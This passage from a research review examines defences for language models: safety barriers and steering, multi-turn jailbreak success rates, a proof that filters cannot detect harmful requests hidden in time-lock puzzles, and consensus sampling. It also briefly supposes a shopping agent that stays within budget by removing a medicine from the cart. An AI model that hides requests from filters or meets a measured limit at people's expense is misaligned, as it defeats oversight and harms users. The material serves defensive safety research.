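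Sim and Park also measured separation directly, as the gap between the average safe and unsafe scores divided by the spread within each group. For the fitted boundary, separation on an unseen collection averaged 0.427 times its training value, and 0.308 times on the hard collections. For the distance to averages, the ratio on the hard collections was 0.945. An engineer who chose a margin for the fitted boundary from the training data would therefore have overestimated it about threefold on the hard collections. The experiment covers single prompts, not answers or steering, so it does not show how much SaP or BarrierSteer would degrade. However, BarrierSteer stopped familiar attacks on Gemma much better than adaptive ones, which is consistent with such degradation.

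*TRACE*, which proposes a competing defence, tested Hu and colleagues' published conversation barrier on Llama 3.1 8B, using seven kinds of multi-turn attack on 120 harmful requests. It set the barrier's threshold at zero, with no added margin. Attacks succeeded 50.6% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% without a defence. Hu and colleagues had reported 12 to 36% for a similar model when the barrier had no margin, but the attacks, requests and judges differed, and *TRACE* allowed the attackers several attempts at each request.

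Success rates vary widely around the average, from 7.5% for two of the attacks to 87.4% for another. Similarity to the training data explains only part of this variation. Two of the seven attacks had also supplied training conversations for the barrier, which cut the success rate of one from 45.0% to 7.5% but the other only from 74.2% to 60.0%. For one attack absent from the training data, the rate fell from 86.7% to 7.5%. *TRACE* concludes that the barrier transfers to some styles of attack and fails on others. The barrier condition is the same for every attack, so nobody could have used it to predict which styles those would be.

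### What an outside filter cannot detect

Better training data would narrow these gaps, but some may be impossible to close from outside the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. Solving one such puzzle means squaring a number many times and keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. Someone who knows the prime factors of n can take a shortcut. For example, when n = 33 = 3 × 11, squaring a number twice leaves the same remainder as squaring it ten times. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. In the proof, a prompt contains a request locked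 in such a puzzle. The model has time to open the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

Besides the existence of such puzzles, this assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internals, that there are many possible harmless prompts, and that the model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them. Ball and colleagues concede that this model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that once looked theoretical, which thieves used in 2016 to steal over $60 million. In another version, the model and a malicious user share a secret, and then even a filter slower than the model fails.

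The result for filters that read the model's answers is stronger in that it holds even for filters that compute for longer than the model does, but weaker in that it relies on a constructed harm, where an answer counts as harmful if it contains a certain locked message. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge from the answer. The theorem therefore matters for harms that a reader cannot see, such as a plan whose consequences emerge later, but not for plainly written instructions. The theorems don't cover filters that read hidden states, so whether those filters work remains open.

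*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) shows that some protection is possible without recognising harm. The method needs several models, at least s of which are safe, but it doesn't require knowing which ones. It draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes each model's probability of giving that answer. It then accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it declines to answer.

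Suppose there are three models and s is 2. An answer that all three would give with equal probability always passes. If one model gives an answer with probability 0.3 and the other two each give it with probability one in a million, it passes about once in 100,000 tries. However harm is defined, the chance of a harmful answer is provably at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If those models each have a risk of one in a million and R is 100, the bound is one in 10,000. The limit on rounds matters here for the same reason as in the resampling table.

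The program may decline to answer when the models disagree. If each round has a 1% chance of accepting an answer, the program declines 37% of the time after 100 rounds, and ordinary language models may overlap very little on long answers. The method offers little protection against prompts that mislead all the models in the same way. Its guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't cover harm that builds up over many answers.

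### Where a score can be trusted

Defenders of barrier methods can accept this gap and still find the theorems useful, because a conditional guarantee shows which assumption to examine after a failure. If an answer is harmful but the score never became negative, the score is wrong. If the score did become negative, the correction or the assumed dynamics are at fault. SaP's failure against the adaptive attack on Qwen2 seems to come from the score, so the remedy there is a better boundary rather than a stronger correction.

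Tests can refute an assumed value of η but cannot establish it. Every successful attack gives a lower limit on the error, so any margin below that limit is too small. Being able to test the assumption is an advantage over a filter with no stated assumptions, but it supports a weaker claim than "provably safe".

Some domains do have a score that can be trusted. Stroebl and colleagues contrast their coding tests with proof checkers, which never accept an invalid proof. A program can keep submitting proofs until one passes, and if the checker wrongly rejects a valid proof, the program only has to try again. Parsers for formal grammars are similar. ReGuard's margins can also be measured, in metres and dollars, although its forecasts of them were often wrong. In such domains an engineer can measure the error or show that it is zero. The remaining risk is that the measured quantity leaves something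 out, as when a shopping agent stays within its budget by removing a medicine from the cart.

### When people disagree about harm

For ordinary text, it is unclear what the true safety score should be. Kalai and colleagues call defining safe outputs "a formidable challenge", and their method is attractive partly because it avoids the task. Training a classifier requires some definition of safe, because the training examples have to be labeled.

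Annotators can agree closely when they share written definitions. To check the labels for *TRACE*, two graduate students independently rated 200 partial conversations after training and discussion. Their agreement on whether the model should answer, answer cautiously or decline was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each student's agreement with the language model that had labelled the training data was 0.81 to 0.82. Because the students applied the same definitions, their agreement shows that the definitions are clear, but not that other people would have chosen them.

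Disagreement about harm sets a minimum value of η for any classifier. If one reasonable person rates a text's harm at 0.2 and another at 0.6, any single score is off by at least 0.2 for one of them. If they rate it 0 and 1, the error is at least 0.5. With the limit on harm at 0.5, even a text with a harm score of zero is only 0.5 below the limit, so a filter that had to satisfy both people and allowed for that error everywhere would block every text. A designer can avoid this by deciding whose rating counts or by using separate limits for different readers and places, but either choice moves the boundary of the safe region.
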